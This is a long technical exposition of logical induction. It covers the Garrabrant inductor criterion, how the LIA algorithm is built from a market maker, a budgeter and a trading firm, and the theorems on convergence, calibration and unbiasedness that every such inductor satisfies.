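A continuous trader cannot switch from buying to selling without passing through a price at which it makes no trade. For example, it might buy one share at 49 cents or less, sell one at 51 cents or more, and change its order steadily in between. It does nothing at 50 cents, so the reasoner can safely set that price. If the trader buys at every price, the reasoner can set the price at $1, and if it sells at every price, the reasoner can set the price at zero. In both cases the trader has nothing to gain.

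*Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2018) uses the same argument for a forecaster who announces probabilities for a series of yes-or-no events while a sceptic bets against them. If the sceptic's strategy is continuous, the forecaster can always choose a probability that prevents the sceptic's capital from growing, whatever the outcome. Garrabrant and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to find safe prices for a market in many sentences.

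The continuity requirement lets a reasoner pass the test despite some real errors, but only errors that can't be detected without reading prices to unlimited precision. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret it as giving traders only finite-precision access to prices, so that each trader ignores sufficiently small differences. Vovk and colleagues discuss an example of such an error, due to the statistician Philip Dawid. An event happens exactly when the forecast for it is below 0.5, so every forecast below 0.5 is too low and every other forecast is too high. The forecasts that Vovk and colleagues recommend for such events approach 0.5. Someone who could always tell which side of 0.5 a forecast was on would find it badly wrong every time, but an observer with any fixed limit on precision would eventually be unable to tell.

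### Comparison with the Dutch book

*Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) describes the criterion as a weak "no Dutch book" condition. It is weaker than the usual condition because it does not require logical omniscience. In other respects it is stricter, because a trader can exploit a market without having a Dutch book against it.

| | Classical Dutch book | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
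| Computing power | No limit | Polynomial time |
| Possible loss | None | Any fixed amount |
| Where the bookmaker or trader must win | In every possible case | In some plausible worlds |
| Winnings required | Any amount above zero | More than any fixed amount, over time |

The limit on computing power removes the objection that a bookmaker can win by knowing more mathematics than the reasoner, but the reasoner must still do some calculation. A program can compute the nth digit of pi in time polynomial in n. Suppose on each day n, the market charges ten cents for a share in the correct value of the nth digit. A trader could compute the digit, buy the share, wait for the proof to appear, and repeat with a later digit, earning 90 cents each time. A Garrabrant inductor must therefore learn to price these digits correctly. If the question on day n is instead about the digit in position 2^n, no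 known method is fast enough, and ten cents may be a reasonable price.

A trader can exploit the market without being certain to profit. Suppose the deductive process never proves or disproves φ, but the market's price for φ falls towards zero. A trader buys one share when the price drops below 50 cents, another when it drops below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on, never spending more than $1 in total. In the plausible worlds where φ is true, each share is worth $1, so the value of its holdings grows without bound. In the plausible worlds where φ is false, it loses only what it spent. This is not a Dutch book, since φ may be false, but it still counts as exploiting the market. The criterion therefore forbids the price of φ from falling to zero, although the probability axioms allow it.

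The criterion is much more lenient about any single day's prices. The agent in the earlier example, who priced A and not-A at $105 together, was open to a Dutch book because of one day's prices. But Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a market's prices on finitely many days never affects whether it is a Garrabrant inductor. Setting every price to zero on day 23, for example, would not stop an inductor from being one, because a trader could make a large profit that day but not an unlimited one.

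*Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) also describes a game in which a sceptic has limited losses and unlimited potential gains. The sceptic must never go into debt, and the forecaster wins if the sceptic's capital stays bounded. However, both players learn each round's outcome before the next begins. A trader in logical sentences may never learn an outcome, so Garrabrant and colleagues need plausible worlds to define its wealth.

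### A reasoner who never bets

A reasoner can fail the test without ever placing a bet. Traders are mathematical functions, and the criterion only concerns what they would gain if they traded at the reasoner's credences. This raises the question of what is wrong with exploitable credences if nobody actually trades on them.

Vovk and colleagues treat the sceptic's capital as a measure of how badly the forecasts fit the events. Suppose the sceptic starts with $1, cannot go into debt, and bets at odds derived from a single probability assignment. According to that assignment, the sceptic has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100. If the sceptic does reach $100, this counts against the forecasts, just as a very improbable test result counts against a statistical hypothesis.

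This reading works well for the market that prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever. The trader keeps getting richer because the reasoner repeats an error every day that a very simple program could correct. Garrabrant and colleagues argue more generally that if a polynomial-time method can identify a pattern in logic and the market never learns to reflect it, a trader can use the method to exploit the market. On this reading, the trader's strategy shows how the reasoner could improve its credences.

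The interpretation has two limits. The 1% figure assumes that the forecasts all come from one coherent probability assignment, and a Garrabrant inductor's prices on a given day may not be coherent. Also, the trader who buys φ as its price falls towards zero has not found an error about any fact that the deductive process will settle. The market's fault is that its price for φ converges to zero, which amounts to certainty that φ is false, although nothing has ruled φ out. The requirement to avoid such certainty is one of open-mindedness rather than accuracy, and someone who cared only about predicting what mathematicians will prove could reject it.

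A reasoner can't use the criterion directly to determine what to believe today. Two reasoners with credences of 98% and 2% in Goldbach's conjecture, an unproved claim about sums of primes, could both be following methods that satisfy the criterion. It applies to the entire infinite sequence of credences, so it can support a reasoner's confidence in its method without showing that any particular credence is reasonable.

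### Why polynomial time

The test must limit which traders count, because no computable market could pass it against every computable trader if the market's deductive process settled questions about what programs output. Suppose each day brings a new sentence that is true exactly if its own price that day is below 50 cents. A trader could run the market's program to find this price before the market opened, then buy a share if the price was below 50 cents and sell one otherwise. It would gain at least 50 cents each time the deductive process settled the answer. The continuity requirement would not prevent this, because the trader could work out its order in advance and ignore the posted prices. For the same reason, a Garrabrant inductor over such a process cannot run in polynomial time, since its traders could then predict its prices.

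This argument does not show that polynomial time is the right limit. Garrabrant and colleagues say in their shorter paper that the choice is not crucial to the definition. In the longer one, they say that a stricter limit, such as time proportional to n², would produce "dumber" inductors that run faster. They chose polynomial time partly for convenience in proofs. For example, a trader that limits itself to one share must track its holdings, and their version does this by writing out all its earlier trades again each day. The work grows with n but remains polynomial. Running two polynomial-time calculations one after the other also takes polynomial time, so traders can easily combine strategies.

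*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) describes a similar market, which supports the view that the choice of trader class is flexible. The paper sketches a proof that no trader in a given class can exploit the market. The proof relies on pooling the traders' trades and on each trader going bankrupt when its money runs out, and it does not need a polynomial time limit.

Polynomial time is also a poor match for what is practical. A trader that needs n^100 steps on day n counts as efficient, even though it would need about 10^30 steps on day 2. The definition excludes a trader whose running time doubles every million days, which is about 2,700 years. This mismatch doesn't affect the criterion, which only concerns the long run, but it would matter to anyone using the criterion to assess an actual reasoner.

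An advantage of a generous limit is that it includes more ways of thinking. In a discussion below Yuan's post, the philosopher David Corfield argued that a fairly complete account of mathematical belief should cover detecting analogies, and the mathematician Mike Shulman asked whether an algorithm for logical induction could do this. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the inventors of the criterion, replied that a Garrabrant inductor learns from an analogy if a program can efficiently generate two matching lists of sentences that tend to be true or false together. Shulman doubted that many real analogies would fit that form. Benson-Tilsen answered that if mathematicians have a procedure for repeatedly making accurate creative leaps, then presumably a polynomial-time trader could use it too, and a Garrabrant inductor would eventually have to predict at least as well as the mathematicians do. This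 answer requires only that the leaps lead to explicit predictions, but a hunch about which ideas are worth exploring may not predict whether any particular sentence is true, and then no trader can bet on it.

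## How a Garrabrant inductor is built

For any deductive process, Garrabrant and colleagues describe a computable reasoner and prove that it meets the logical induction criterion. Meeting it is difficult because there are infinitely many efficient traders, and each can adjust its orders to the prices. Their algorithm has three components. The market maker sets prices that a single trader cannot profit from. The budgeter limits how much a trader can lose. The trading firm combines all the efficient traders into one, so that the market maker has only one opponent.

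### Setting prices against one trader

The market maker receives a trading strategy for day n as a formula, which specifies how many shares of each sentence the trader would buy at any prices. Let V be a list of prices for the sentences in the formula, and let T(φ, V) be the number of shares of φ that the trader would buy at those prices, negative if it would sell. The proof uses a rule for adjusting prices:

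fix(V)(φ) = max(0, min(1, V(φ) + T(φ, V)))

The rule raises the price of any sentence the trader would buy and lowers the price of any it would sell, but keeps every price between 0 and 1. Only the direction of the change matters, so the rule can add a number of shares to a price, though Garrabrant and colleagues admit this is odd.

The possible price lists for m sentences form a cube with m dimensions. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that any continuous function from such a cube to itself leaves at least one point unmoved. The adjustment rule is continuous because trading strategies are, so there is a price list V that it does not change. At those prices, each sentence falls under one of three cases:

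- The trader does not trade φ.
- The trader buys φ, and its price is already $1, since otherwise the rule would have raised it.
- The trader sells φ, and its price is already $0, since otherwise the rule would have lowered it.

In a world W, the trade is worth the sum of T(φ, V) × (W(φ) − V(φ)) over all sentences φ, where W(φ) is 1 if φ is true in W and 0 if it is false. The trader can't profit from buying a share at $1 or selling one at $0, so no term in the sum is positive. The trader therefore gains nothing in any world, including worlds that violate the truth tables.

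The exact prices may be irrational numbers. For example, a trader that buys 1/2 − p² shares at price p stops trading only at 1/√2, or about 70.7 cents. The market maker therefore looks for rational prices at which the trader gains at most 2^-n dollars in any world.

Such prices always exist. There are infinitely many worlds, but only the truth values of the m sentences in the formula affect the trade, so at most 2^m cases need checking. The trader's largest gain across these cases varies continuously with the prices and is zero or less at the fixed point. It therefore stays below 2^-n at all prices close enough to the fixed point, and some of those prices are rational. The market maker tries rational price lists one by one until one passes.

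A trader that faces these prices every day gains at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... dollars, so its total gain stays below $1. Because its gains are bounded, it does not exploit the market. Any series of positive allowances with a finite sum would work in place of 2^-n.

### Limiting what a trader can lose

If the market maker simply added up the traders' orders, one trader could exploit the market for unlimited gains while another's unlimited losses kept the total near zero. The budgeter prevents this by giving each trader a budget of b dollars and reducing any order that could overspend it.

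Suppose a trader has a budget of $1. In worlds where φ is true, its earlier trades have lost 60 cents, so it has 40 cents left. It now tries to sell two shares of φ at 60 cents each. If φ is true, it receives $1.20 and pays out $2, a loss of 80 cents. The budgeter halves the order, so the trader sells one share and loses at most the 40 cents it has left.

In general, the budgeter multiplies today's order Tn by the smallest value, over all the worlds consistent with Dn, of

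1 / max(1, −W(Tn) / (b + W(T1 + ... + Tn−1)))

The numerator of the inner fraction is what the trader would lose today in world W, and the denominator is what it has left in that world. If today's loss in each plausible world is no more than the trader has left there, the multiplier is 1 and the order is unchanged. The multiplier varies continuously with today's prices, so the reduced order is still a legitimate trading strategy.

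The budgeter also stops a trader permanently once its unreduced trades would have lost b dollars or more in some plausible world. It can therefore shut down a good trader, because the stop remains even if the deductive process later rules that world out. The trader in the earlier example, which bought "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, was down $9.50 in some plausible worlds before the proof appeared. The budgeter would have stopped it after two shares if its budget had been $1, but would never have interfered if its budget had been $10.

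Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the budgeter keeps a trader with budget b from losing more than b dollars in any plausible world, and that it doesn't change the trades of a trader whose own losses always stay below b. A trader that exploits a market has limited losses by definition, so any large enough budget leaves its trades unchanged.

### Combining all the traders

The trading firm needs a list of every efficient trader, but no program can determine in general whether another program runs in polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this problem by listing every pair of a program and a polynomial f. On day n, the firm runs the program for at most f(n) steps. If the program has not produced a valid strategy by then, the pair makes no trades that day. Every pair therefore defines an efficient trader, and every efficient trader appears at least once, paired with a polynomial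 that bounds its running time.

The firm does not know which budget a trader needs, so it runs a separate copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget. The copy of trader k with budget b has weight 2^(−k−b), and the firm's order on day n is the weighted sum

Fn = Σ 2^(−k−b) × (the order of trader k with budget b on day n)

over all k from 1 to n and all b from 1 upwards. Traders later in the list have smaller weights, which makes the weights resemble a prior over trading strategies. Trader k joins on day k, so the firm runs only n traders on day n. Joining late changes a trader's total gains by a fixed amount at most, so it can't turn an unlimited gain into a limited one.

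The sum over budgets is infinite, but the firm can still compute it. For each trader on the list, the firm can work out a limit on how much the trader's orders so far could lose. All copies with budgets above that limit place the same order, so the firm can add their weights and treat them as a single copy.

The weights also limit the firm's total loss. A copy with budget b can lose at most b dollars, so the firm can lose at most the sum of 2^(−k−b) × b over every k and b. The powers 2^(−k) add up to 1 and the terms b × 2^(−b) add up to 2, so the limit is $2. The other copies can therefore never cost the firm more than $2, and in every plausible world

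value of the firm's holdings ≥ 2^(−k−b) × (value of one copy's holdings) − 2

If any one copy makes unlimited gains, so does the firm.

### The daily loop and the proof

Each day, the firm uses the past prices to build its order as a formula in today's prices. The market maker then searches for prices at which that order gains at most 2^-n dollars in any world, and those become the reasoner's credences for the day:

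Pn = MarketMaker(Fn, P1, ..., Pn−1)

Garrabrant and colleagues call this algorithm LIA, for "logical induction algorithm". The firm supplies its order for every possible price before the market maker chooses one, so today's orders and today's prices can depend on each other without circularity.

The proof that LIA is a Garrabrant inductor is by contradiction. Suppose some efficient trader exploits its prices. The trader's losses have a limit, so for some budget b its copy trades without interference and makes unlimited gains. The firm holds a fixed fraction of that copy and can lose at most $2 on all the others, so the firm makes unlimited gains too. But the market maker keeps the firm's gains below $1, so no efficient trader can exploit the prices.

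Together, the two bounds imply that the copy of trader k with budget b always has less than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars in winnings, because the firm's holdings are always worth less than $1. For the twentieth trader on the list with a budget of $10, that limit is about $3.2 billion. The criterion requires only that the limit be finite, but LIA can make very expensive mistakes before it learns from a trader far down the list.

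### A toy market

Suppose the list contains only two traders, and both trade a single sentence φ. At price p, trader 1 buys 0.8 − p shares, so it buys below 80 cents and sells above. Trader 2 buys 0.2 − p shares. Today is day 2, and neither has traded before. Neither order could lose as much as $1, so all copies of a trader place the same order. The copies of trader 1 have weights of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to 1/2, and those of trader 2 add up to 1/4. The firm's order is

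0.5 × (0.8 − p) + 0.25 × (0.2 − p) = 0.45 − 0.75p

| Price of φ | Trader 1's order | Trader 2's order | Firm's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| $0.20 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| $0.40 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.15 |
| $0.60 | 0.20 | −0.40 | 0.00 |
| $0.80 | 0.00 | −0.60 | −0.15 |
| $1.00 | −0.20 | −0.80 | −0.30 |

The market clears at 60 cents. At that price trader 1 buys 0.2 shares and trader 2 sells 0.4, but trader 1 has twice the weight, so their orders cancel. The clearing price is the average of 80 and 20 cents, with trader 1's 80 counted twice. The adjustment rule gives the same answer, since it moves a price of p to 0.45 + 0.25p, and 0.6 is the only price it leaves unchanged.

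However, the market maker need not find this price on day 2, because it only has to keep the firm's possible gain to 25 cents or less. At a price of 20 cents, for example, the firm buys 0.3 shares and gains 24 cents if φ is true. Any price from about 19 to 95 cents is acceptable, and LIA adopts whichever comes first in its list of rational numbers, so its earliest credences depend partly on how its programmer ordered that list. If the same orders arrived on day 10, the limit would be about a tenth of a cent, and only prices between about 59.7 and 60.2 cents would be acceptable.

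### What happens when a proof arrives

Only the budgeter uses the deductive process directly, and it does so to decide what a trader can afford. The market maker never checks whether a sentence has a proof, so a proof changes LIA's credences only through the traders' orders.

Suppose the deductive process proves φ on day 3. A third trader joins that day, with a total weight of 1/8, and buys 1 − p shares of any sentence that has already been proved. If the other two traders ignore the proof and place the same orders as before, the firm's order is 0.575 − 0.875p, and the price rises only to about 66 cents.

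Trader 2 now sells about 0.46 shares a day and loses about 16 cents a day in every world that remains plausible. Its $1 copy runs out of money after about six days. That copy had half of trader 2's weight, so the price then rises to about 73 cents. The copies with larger budgets last longer but have less weight. Trader 1 makes money until the price passes 80 cents, then sells too cheaply and starts to lose. The price approaches $1 only as the copies of both traders go broke one after another, which takes longer and longer because their daily losses shrink as the price rises. In the full algorithm, other traders would join each day and might speed this up or slow it down, but LIA has no rule that sets the price of a proved sentence to $1.

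LIA also works without any information about what its sentences mean. Garrabrant and colleagues describe connecting it to a program that lists theorems of arithmetic but replaces each basic sentence with a number. LIA would receive only facts such as "92305 or 19666 is true" and "8517 is false", and it would still develop accurate credences about arithmetic in the long run. If the program listed theorems of set theory instead, LIA would learn about set theory.

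*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* objects that this makes the method depend on a theory chosen in advance. A Garrabrant inductor does not explain why anyone should believe the axioms of arithmetic. The paper argues that, ideally, people would trust a formal theory because traders who use it make a lot of money. In LIA, a trader who bets against the axioms loses because the deductive process has ruled out the worlds in which it would win, so its losses are not evidence for the axioms.

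### Running time and convergence

Garrabrant and colleagues designed the algorithm to make the theorems clear, not to run efficiently, and they call its running time "abysmal". They don't give a formula for it, because it depends on the order in which the program lists traders and rational numbers.

The price search alone can take a huge amount of computation. If the firm's order contains ten sentences and the market maker considers only prices in whole cents, there are 101^10, or about 10^20, possible price lists. The market maker may have to check each list against all 1,024 combinations of true and false. Each extra sentence multiplies the number of price lists by 101 and doubles the number of combinations. The permitted gain also shrinks over the days, so whole cents soon become too coarse.

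Users also can't direct the algorithm to a particular question. On any day, it gives a price of zero to every sentence outside the firm's order, whether or not the sentence is true. Someone interested in Goldbach's conjecture has to wait for traders that bet on it to appear in the list, while the algorithm spends most of its time on other sentences.

Garrabrant and colleagues expect a tradeoff between how long an inductor takes to compute each day's prices and how many days its prices take to settle, but they leave the size of that tradeoff as an open problem. They do prove one limit on every Garrabrant inductor over a theory that can describe computer programs. No single program can calculate, for every provable sentence φ and every margin ε, a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε.

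To see why, suppose there were such a program, and call its answer f(φ, ε). It could then be used to decide whether any given sentence φ is provable, by running two searches at once:

1. Look for a proof of φ.
2. Look for a margin ε and a day n later than f(φ, ε) on which the price of φ is at most 1 − ε.

If φ is provable, the first search succeeds, and the second must fail because f's deadlines are correct for every margin. If φ is not provable, the first search fails. The price of φ then settles at a value below $1, because a Garrabrant inductor's prices converge to $1 only for sentences that its theory proves. For a small enough ε, the price stays below 1 − ε from some day on, so the second search succeeds. One of the two searches would therefore always finish and give the right answer. But no program can decide provability in such theories, as mathematicians have known since the 1930s.

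This limit applies to other reasoners too. Suppose a reasoner has credence 0.5 in every sentence until it finds a proof or a disproof. A deadline for its credence in φ to rise would be a deadline for finding a proof of φ, and no program can calculate such a deadline for every provable sentence. Some provable sentences may still reach a high price quickly. Each has some day after which its price stays above 99 cents, but no general method can calculate in advance when that day will come.

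### Why an inductor has to be slower than its traders

A more efficient design could require less computation, but no Garrabrant inductor can run in polynomial time if its deductive process settles questions about what programs output. If one did, a polynomial-time trader could calculate the inductor's prices in advance and win at least 50 cents on each of the self-referential sentences described earlier.

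The trader must also limit its risk, because each bet counts as a possible loss until the deductive process settles the sentence. It can do this by waiting for each bet to be settled before placing another. If the deductive process is slow to run, the trader can run it for a limited number of steps each day and get the answer late. The trader never has more than 50 cents at risk on an unsettled bet, and its winnings grow without limit.

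LIA avoids the problem because computing its prices takes more than polynomial time, so its traders cannot work them out in advance. The market maker, however, receives every trader's full order as a formula before it sets prices. A Garrabrant inductor can therefore learn from every polynomial-time method only by using more computation than any of them.

*logical predictors cannot dominate their own complexity class* gives a similar theorem for programs that predict a sequence of bits. One predictor dominates another if the probability it gives to the correct sequence is always at least some fixed fraction of the probability the other gives. Under the theorem, a predictor with a given limit on its running time cannot, in general, dominate all predictors with the same limit. Suppose each bit of the sequence is the one to which a predictor gives the lower probability. That predictor gives the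 first n bits a probability of at most 2^-n. A second program can run the same predictor and give probability 1 to whichever bit the predictor rates less likely, so it gives the first n bits a probability of 1.

### Other versions and software

The construction needs only a deductive process and a way to list the traders, so it also works for other classes of traders, such as those that run in linear time. Garrabrant and colleagues also suggest that traders could sample "true" or "false" for each sentence, with probabilities set by its price, instead of reading the price. *Oracle Induction Proofs* works out another variant, which limits both the traders' running time and their calls to an oracle, a device that answers certain questions in a single step.

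An inductor built for polynomial-time traders contains one for much more powerful traders. *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* considers only the prices on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536, 4,294,967,296 and so on, where the nth day in the series is day 2^(2^n). It sketches a proof that these prices form an inductor that exponential-time traders cannot exploit. Day 2^(2^n) is so late that a polynomial-time trader in the original market has time to do whatever an exponential-time trader could do by its nth trade. A reasoner can therefore withstand stronger traders without changing its algorithm if it thinks for longer before announcing its credences, though the wait soon becomes very long.

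Monastic Academy's *Logical induction in Python* is a small, working implementation of the algorithm. It follows the construction in the 2016 paper and favors simplicity over efficiency. At each update, the user supplies an observation and a trading algorithm. The package doesn't enumerate all possible traders, so it protects only against the ones supplied. In its sample output, the first update assigns credence 1 to "the sky is blue" and credence 0 to "the sky is blue or the sky is green". The second update swaps the two credences. The first pair is incoherent, but the criterion allows such errors on any finite number of days.

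Garrabrant and colleagues suggest a more practical approach for a limited subject. A programmer could choose a set of very fast traders and use a standard approximation method, such as gradient descent, to find prices at which those traders trade little. Garrabrant and colleagues leave it as an empirical question whether such a program would learn to respect logical patterns. They have some hope because programs inspired by Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that no computer can run, often predict well in practice. But the proof for LIA relies on including every efficient trader, so it would not cover a program that used only some of them.

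Sources also disagree about how far the method extends beyond mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues say the basic sentences could also describe the pixels of a webcam image, and that one inductor could learn about images and arithmetic together. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* doubts that the method extends easily beyond formal logic. It grants that a Garrabrant inductor does something like learning from experience about sentences its theory leaves open, but objects that this learning makes no use of the structure of first-order logic, such as the relation between a general claim and its instances. The objection arises because the budgeter checks worlds only against truth tables and treats a general claim as one more basic sentence. An inductor can still learn how a general claim relates to its instances, but only from the theorems it receives and the traders that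 profit from them.

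## What a Garrabrant inductor is guaranteed to learn

Garrabrant and colleagues prove many theorems about the prices of every Garrabrant inductor, not just LIA. Most of the proofs describe an efficient trader that would exploit the market if its prices lacked the property being proved. The theorems assume that the deductive process eventually rules out exactly the worlds that conflict with a consistent theory, such as Peano arithmetic.

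### Prices settle down

The convergence theorem states that the price of every sentence φ tends to a limit:

P∞(φ) = lim Pn(φ) as n → ∞

If the price kept swinging between two levels, a trader could exploit the market by repeatedly buying one share near the lower level and selling it near the higher one, phasing in its orders to meet the continuity requirement.

Skyrms's convergence result was weaker because a coherent agent is certain that its credences will settle but can be wrong, like the Bayesian with two false hypotheses about a fair coin. The theorem for Garrabrant inductors does not assume that any true hypothesis started with positive credence.

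In Demski's *Radical Probabilism*, the classical Bayesian answers the coin example by adopting Laplace's rule of succession. After h heads in n tosses, this rule gives heads on the next toss a credence of (h + 1)/(n + 2), which works for a coin of any fixed bias. Jeffrey replies with a coin that lands heads 5 times, then tails 25 times, then heads 125 times, and so on. The rule gives heads a credence of 0.83 after the first 155 tosses and 0.17 after the next 625, which are all tails, and the credence never converges. The Bayesian can add a hypothesis about runs, but Jeffrey can then look for a sequence that defeats the new prior.

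The convergence theorem alone would not help with this coin, because it covers one sentence at a time and "the next toss will land heads" is a different sentence each day. It also does not establish how soon a price settles, or whether the limit is sensible for a sentence that the theory can neither prove nor refute.

The limits do at least fit together, because P∞ obeys the axioms of probability. By a result of Gaifman's from 1964, this follows from three conditions:

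- If the theory proves φ, then P∞(φ) = 1.
- If the theory refutes φ, then P∞(φ) = 0.
- If the theory proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P∞(φ or ψ) = P∞(φ) + P∞(ψ).

The trader that bought "1 + 1 = 2" every day shows why the first condition holds, and a trader that sells refuted sentences shows why the second does. Suppose the last condition fails because φ and ψ exclude each other and their prices settle at 30 and 40 cents, but the price of "φ or ψ" settles at 80. A trader could sell a share of "φ or ψ", buy one share each of φ and ψ, and keep 10 cents. Once the deductive process has ruled out the worlds in which both are true, the shares' payouts cancel in every plausible world, and the trader can repeat the trade daily.

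An algorithm that Demski published in 2012 already achieved coherence in the limit. This requirement is weak on its own because it doesn't constrain beliefs on any finite day.

### Patterns learned before the proofs arrive

Let φ1, φ2, φ3, ... be a list of theorems that some program can write out in polynomial time. The provability induction theorem states that

Pn(φn) → 1 as n → ∞

For a list of refutable sentences, the prices tend to 0. The program that generates the list has to write the sentences quickly, but it doesn't have to prove them. For example, suppose a very slow program f always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the theory cannot prove this in general. The sentence "f outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n" is easy to write, but proving it may require running f for a very long time. For all large enough n, the inductor still prices the nth sentence close to $1 by day n.

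Otherwise, the price of φn on day n would fall below some level, say 90 cents, infinitely often. A trader could buy a share on one of those days, wait for the proof, gain at least 10 cents, and repeat this with the next underpriced theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy and the list of theorems to Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims. After checking enough of them, Hardy could trust new claims that he was far from being able to prove.

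Checking the nth sentence on the nth day is an arbitrary choice. A program that writes out only sentences 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on is also efficient, so the inductor eventually prices sentence n² correctly by day n too. A further theorem shows that if the limits P∞(φn) approach an efficiently computable list of values, then for large n the price of φn stays close to the nth value on the list from day n onwards.

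However, the theorem puts no bound on how long learning takes, and it may take very long. Suppose the nth proof appears on day 2^n. A trader that buys φ10 on day 10 must wait until day 1,024 for its ten cents. If it then buys φ1024, it must wait until day 2^1024, a number with 309 digits. Garrabrant and colleagues note that cleverer traders would profit faster. But the theorem requires only a trader whose profits eventually grow without bound, and it guarantees nothing about any particular sentence on the list.

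Inductors also learn how sentences are related. If the theory proves, for each n, that exactly one sentence in the nth list is true, the total of their prices on day n approaches $1 as n grows. If the total kept exceeding $1.05, a trader could profit by selling one share of each sentence and waiting until every plausible world made exactly one of them true. Garrabrant and colleagues extend this to every linear inequality between truth values that a program can list in polynomial time. For example, if exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, but it is hard to tell which, the inductor learns to keep the total of the seven prices near $3, even as discoveries about individual sentences change their prices. This provides some coherence at finite times, which the limit theorem does not guarantee.

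### Calibration and Dawid's theorem

Many of a reasoner's prices will not be close to either zero or a dollar, and these need a different test, such as calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a probability of 80% happen about 80% of the time, and similarly for other probabilities.

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) proved that a coherent Bayesian expects to be calibrated. *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (Belot, 2013) explains the result with a forecaster who gives a probability of snow each day, conditioning on the weather so far. A computable rule selects the days on which the forecasts are checked, using the past weather and that day's forecast. Whatever the forecaster's prior, it gives probability 1 to the forecasts being calibrated on the selected days. Dawid thought this result had "destructive implications" for the theory of coherence.

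The forecaster's certainty can be misplaced. Oakes (1985) described a strategy for nature under which it rains with frequency f(a), different from a, on days when the forecast probability of rain is a. Belot uses a simpler version, the earlier example of an event that happens exactly when its forecast probability is below 0.5.

Belot proves that such failures are typical in a sense used in topology. If two players take turns extending a record of snowy and snowless days, the second can ruin the forecaster's calibration, whatever the first does, by contradicting its forecasts for long enough on every turn. Belot concludes that if rationality means coherence and conditioning, it requires people to be certain of success at a task where success is rare. But something rare in this topological sense can still be probable. Sequences of coin tosses in which the proportion of heads tends to 1/2 are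 also rare, yet a fair coin produces one with probability 1.

Demski's simpler point is that conditioning has no step that corrects miscalibration. The Bayesian with the fair coin gives heads a probability of about 0.65 or more whenever heads lead by at least four, and never adjusts even though heads come up half the time on those occasions. A person who recorded their forecasts would notice the mismatch without needing another hypothesis about the coin.

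Demski supports calibration with a betting argument. If claims that an agent prices at 80 cents are true 90% of the time, a bookmaker can pay 85 cents for each and still gain 5 cents on average. This is not a Dutch book, because the profit is not guaranteed. But the logical induction criterion forbids such a pattern of errors if a trader can profit from it with limited risk.

### Two guarantees against bias

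Garrabrant and colleagues prove two theorems about lists of sentences that the theory eventually settles. The lists must again be efficient to write. To state the theorems, give each day i a weight wi between 0 and 1, with an infinite total over all days. An efficient program must specify how the weights depend on the prices so far, and they must vary continuously with those prices. The average error up to day n is then

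Bn = Σ wi × (Pi(φi) − ti) / Σ wi

where both sums run over days 1 to n, and ti is 1 if φi is true and 0 if it is false. The weights could select even-numbered days, for instance, or days when the price is close to 80 cents.

By the recurring unbiasedness theorem, Bn comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often, so if it converges, it converges to 0. Calibration follows by choosing weights that select the days when the price is in some interval. If the proportion of true sentences on those days converges, its limit lies in that interval. Unbiasedness is stronger than calibration. Suppose a reasoner prices every sentence at 80 cents, while all the odd-numbered sentences and 60% of the even-numbered ones are true. The reasoner is perfectly calibrated, but its average error is 20 cents under weights that select the odd-numbered days.

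If prices were too low by at least ten cents on average from some day on, a trader could spread a dollar of purchases over a stretch of days long enough to outweigh all the earlier days. It could then wait for the deductive process to settle the sentences it bought, and repeat. This strategy can fail if the average error keeps changing sign, because a stretch may end when prices are too high on average.

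Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which this happens. A list consists of clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 sentences and so on. Every sentence in a cluster states that the same very late digit of pi is even. If a reasoner has no way to predict these digits, 50 cents is the right price for each sentence. But at the end of each cluster, that cluster makes up about 90% of the list so far, so the proportion of true sentences is either at least 90% or at most 10%. The reasoner looks calibrated only on the rare days when the proportion passes 50%, and the recurring theorem guarantees no more than that.

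The stronger theorem requires feedback. If the weights select only days far enough apart that a program can work out whether each selected sentence was true before the next one comes up, then Bn tends to 0.

Feedback helps because it lets a trader calculate its current wealth before each bet and stake a fixed fraction of it. Suppose the trader starts with $1 and, on each selected day, buys 0.05 shares for each dollar of its wealth. If prices have been too low by ten cents on average over N such days, its wealth is at least e^(N/400) dollars, or about $22,000 after 4,000 bets. Its wealth never falls below zero, so it exploits the market if the average error is that large infinitely often, even if the error shrinks in between.

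Dawid's theorem also relies on feedback, since the forecaster sees each day's weather before making the next forecast. But it describes what the forecaster expects, whereas these theorems describe how accurate the prices actually are. They do not contradict Oakes, because weights that vary continuously with the price cannot sharply separate prices just below 50 cents from those just above.

### Sequences that look random

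Even an average error of zero leaves room for prices that are too high on some days and too low on others. For lists with no detectable pattern, Garrabrant and colleagues can say what the price will be each day, at least in the long run. They call a list pseudorandom with frequency p if, for every weighting of the kind just described, the weighted proportion of true sentences tends to p. Their theorem states that in this case

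Pn(φn) → p as n → ∞

For example, let φn be the claim that a particular digit of pi is a 7, where the digit's position grows so fast with n that no efficient method can predict the digit. If these claims are pseudorandom with frequency 10%, their prices on day n tend to ten cents. If the price were instead above 15 cents infinitely often, a trader could sell on those days. An admissible weighting can select those days, so by the definition of pseudorandomness only 10% of the sentences the trader sold would be true, and it would gain at least five cents a share on average.

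The clusters do not count as pseudorandom under this definition, because the proportion of true sentences never converges. A broader version of the theorem limits the total weight that a test may place between day n and some later day f(n), so that a thousand copies of one question cannot count as a thousand separate cases. Under this version, if the digits are unpredictable, the clusters count as pseudorandom with frequency 50%, and their prices tend to 50 cents. These prices are right, even though the inductor's calibration record in this case often looks terrible.

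The theorem does not show that late digits of pi are unpredictable. Each price moves from ten cents to 0 or 1 after the deductive process determines the corresponding digit.

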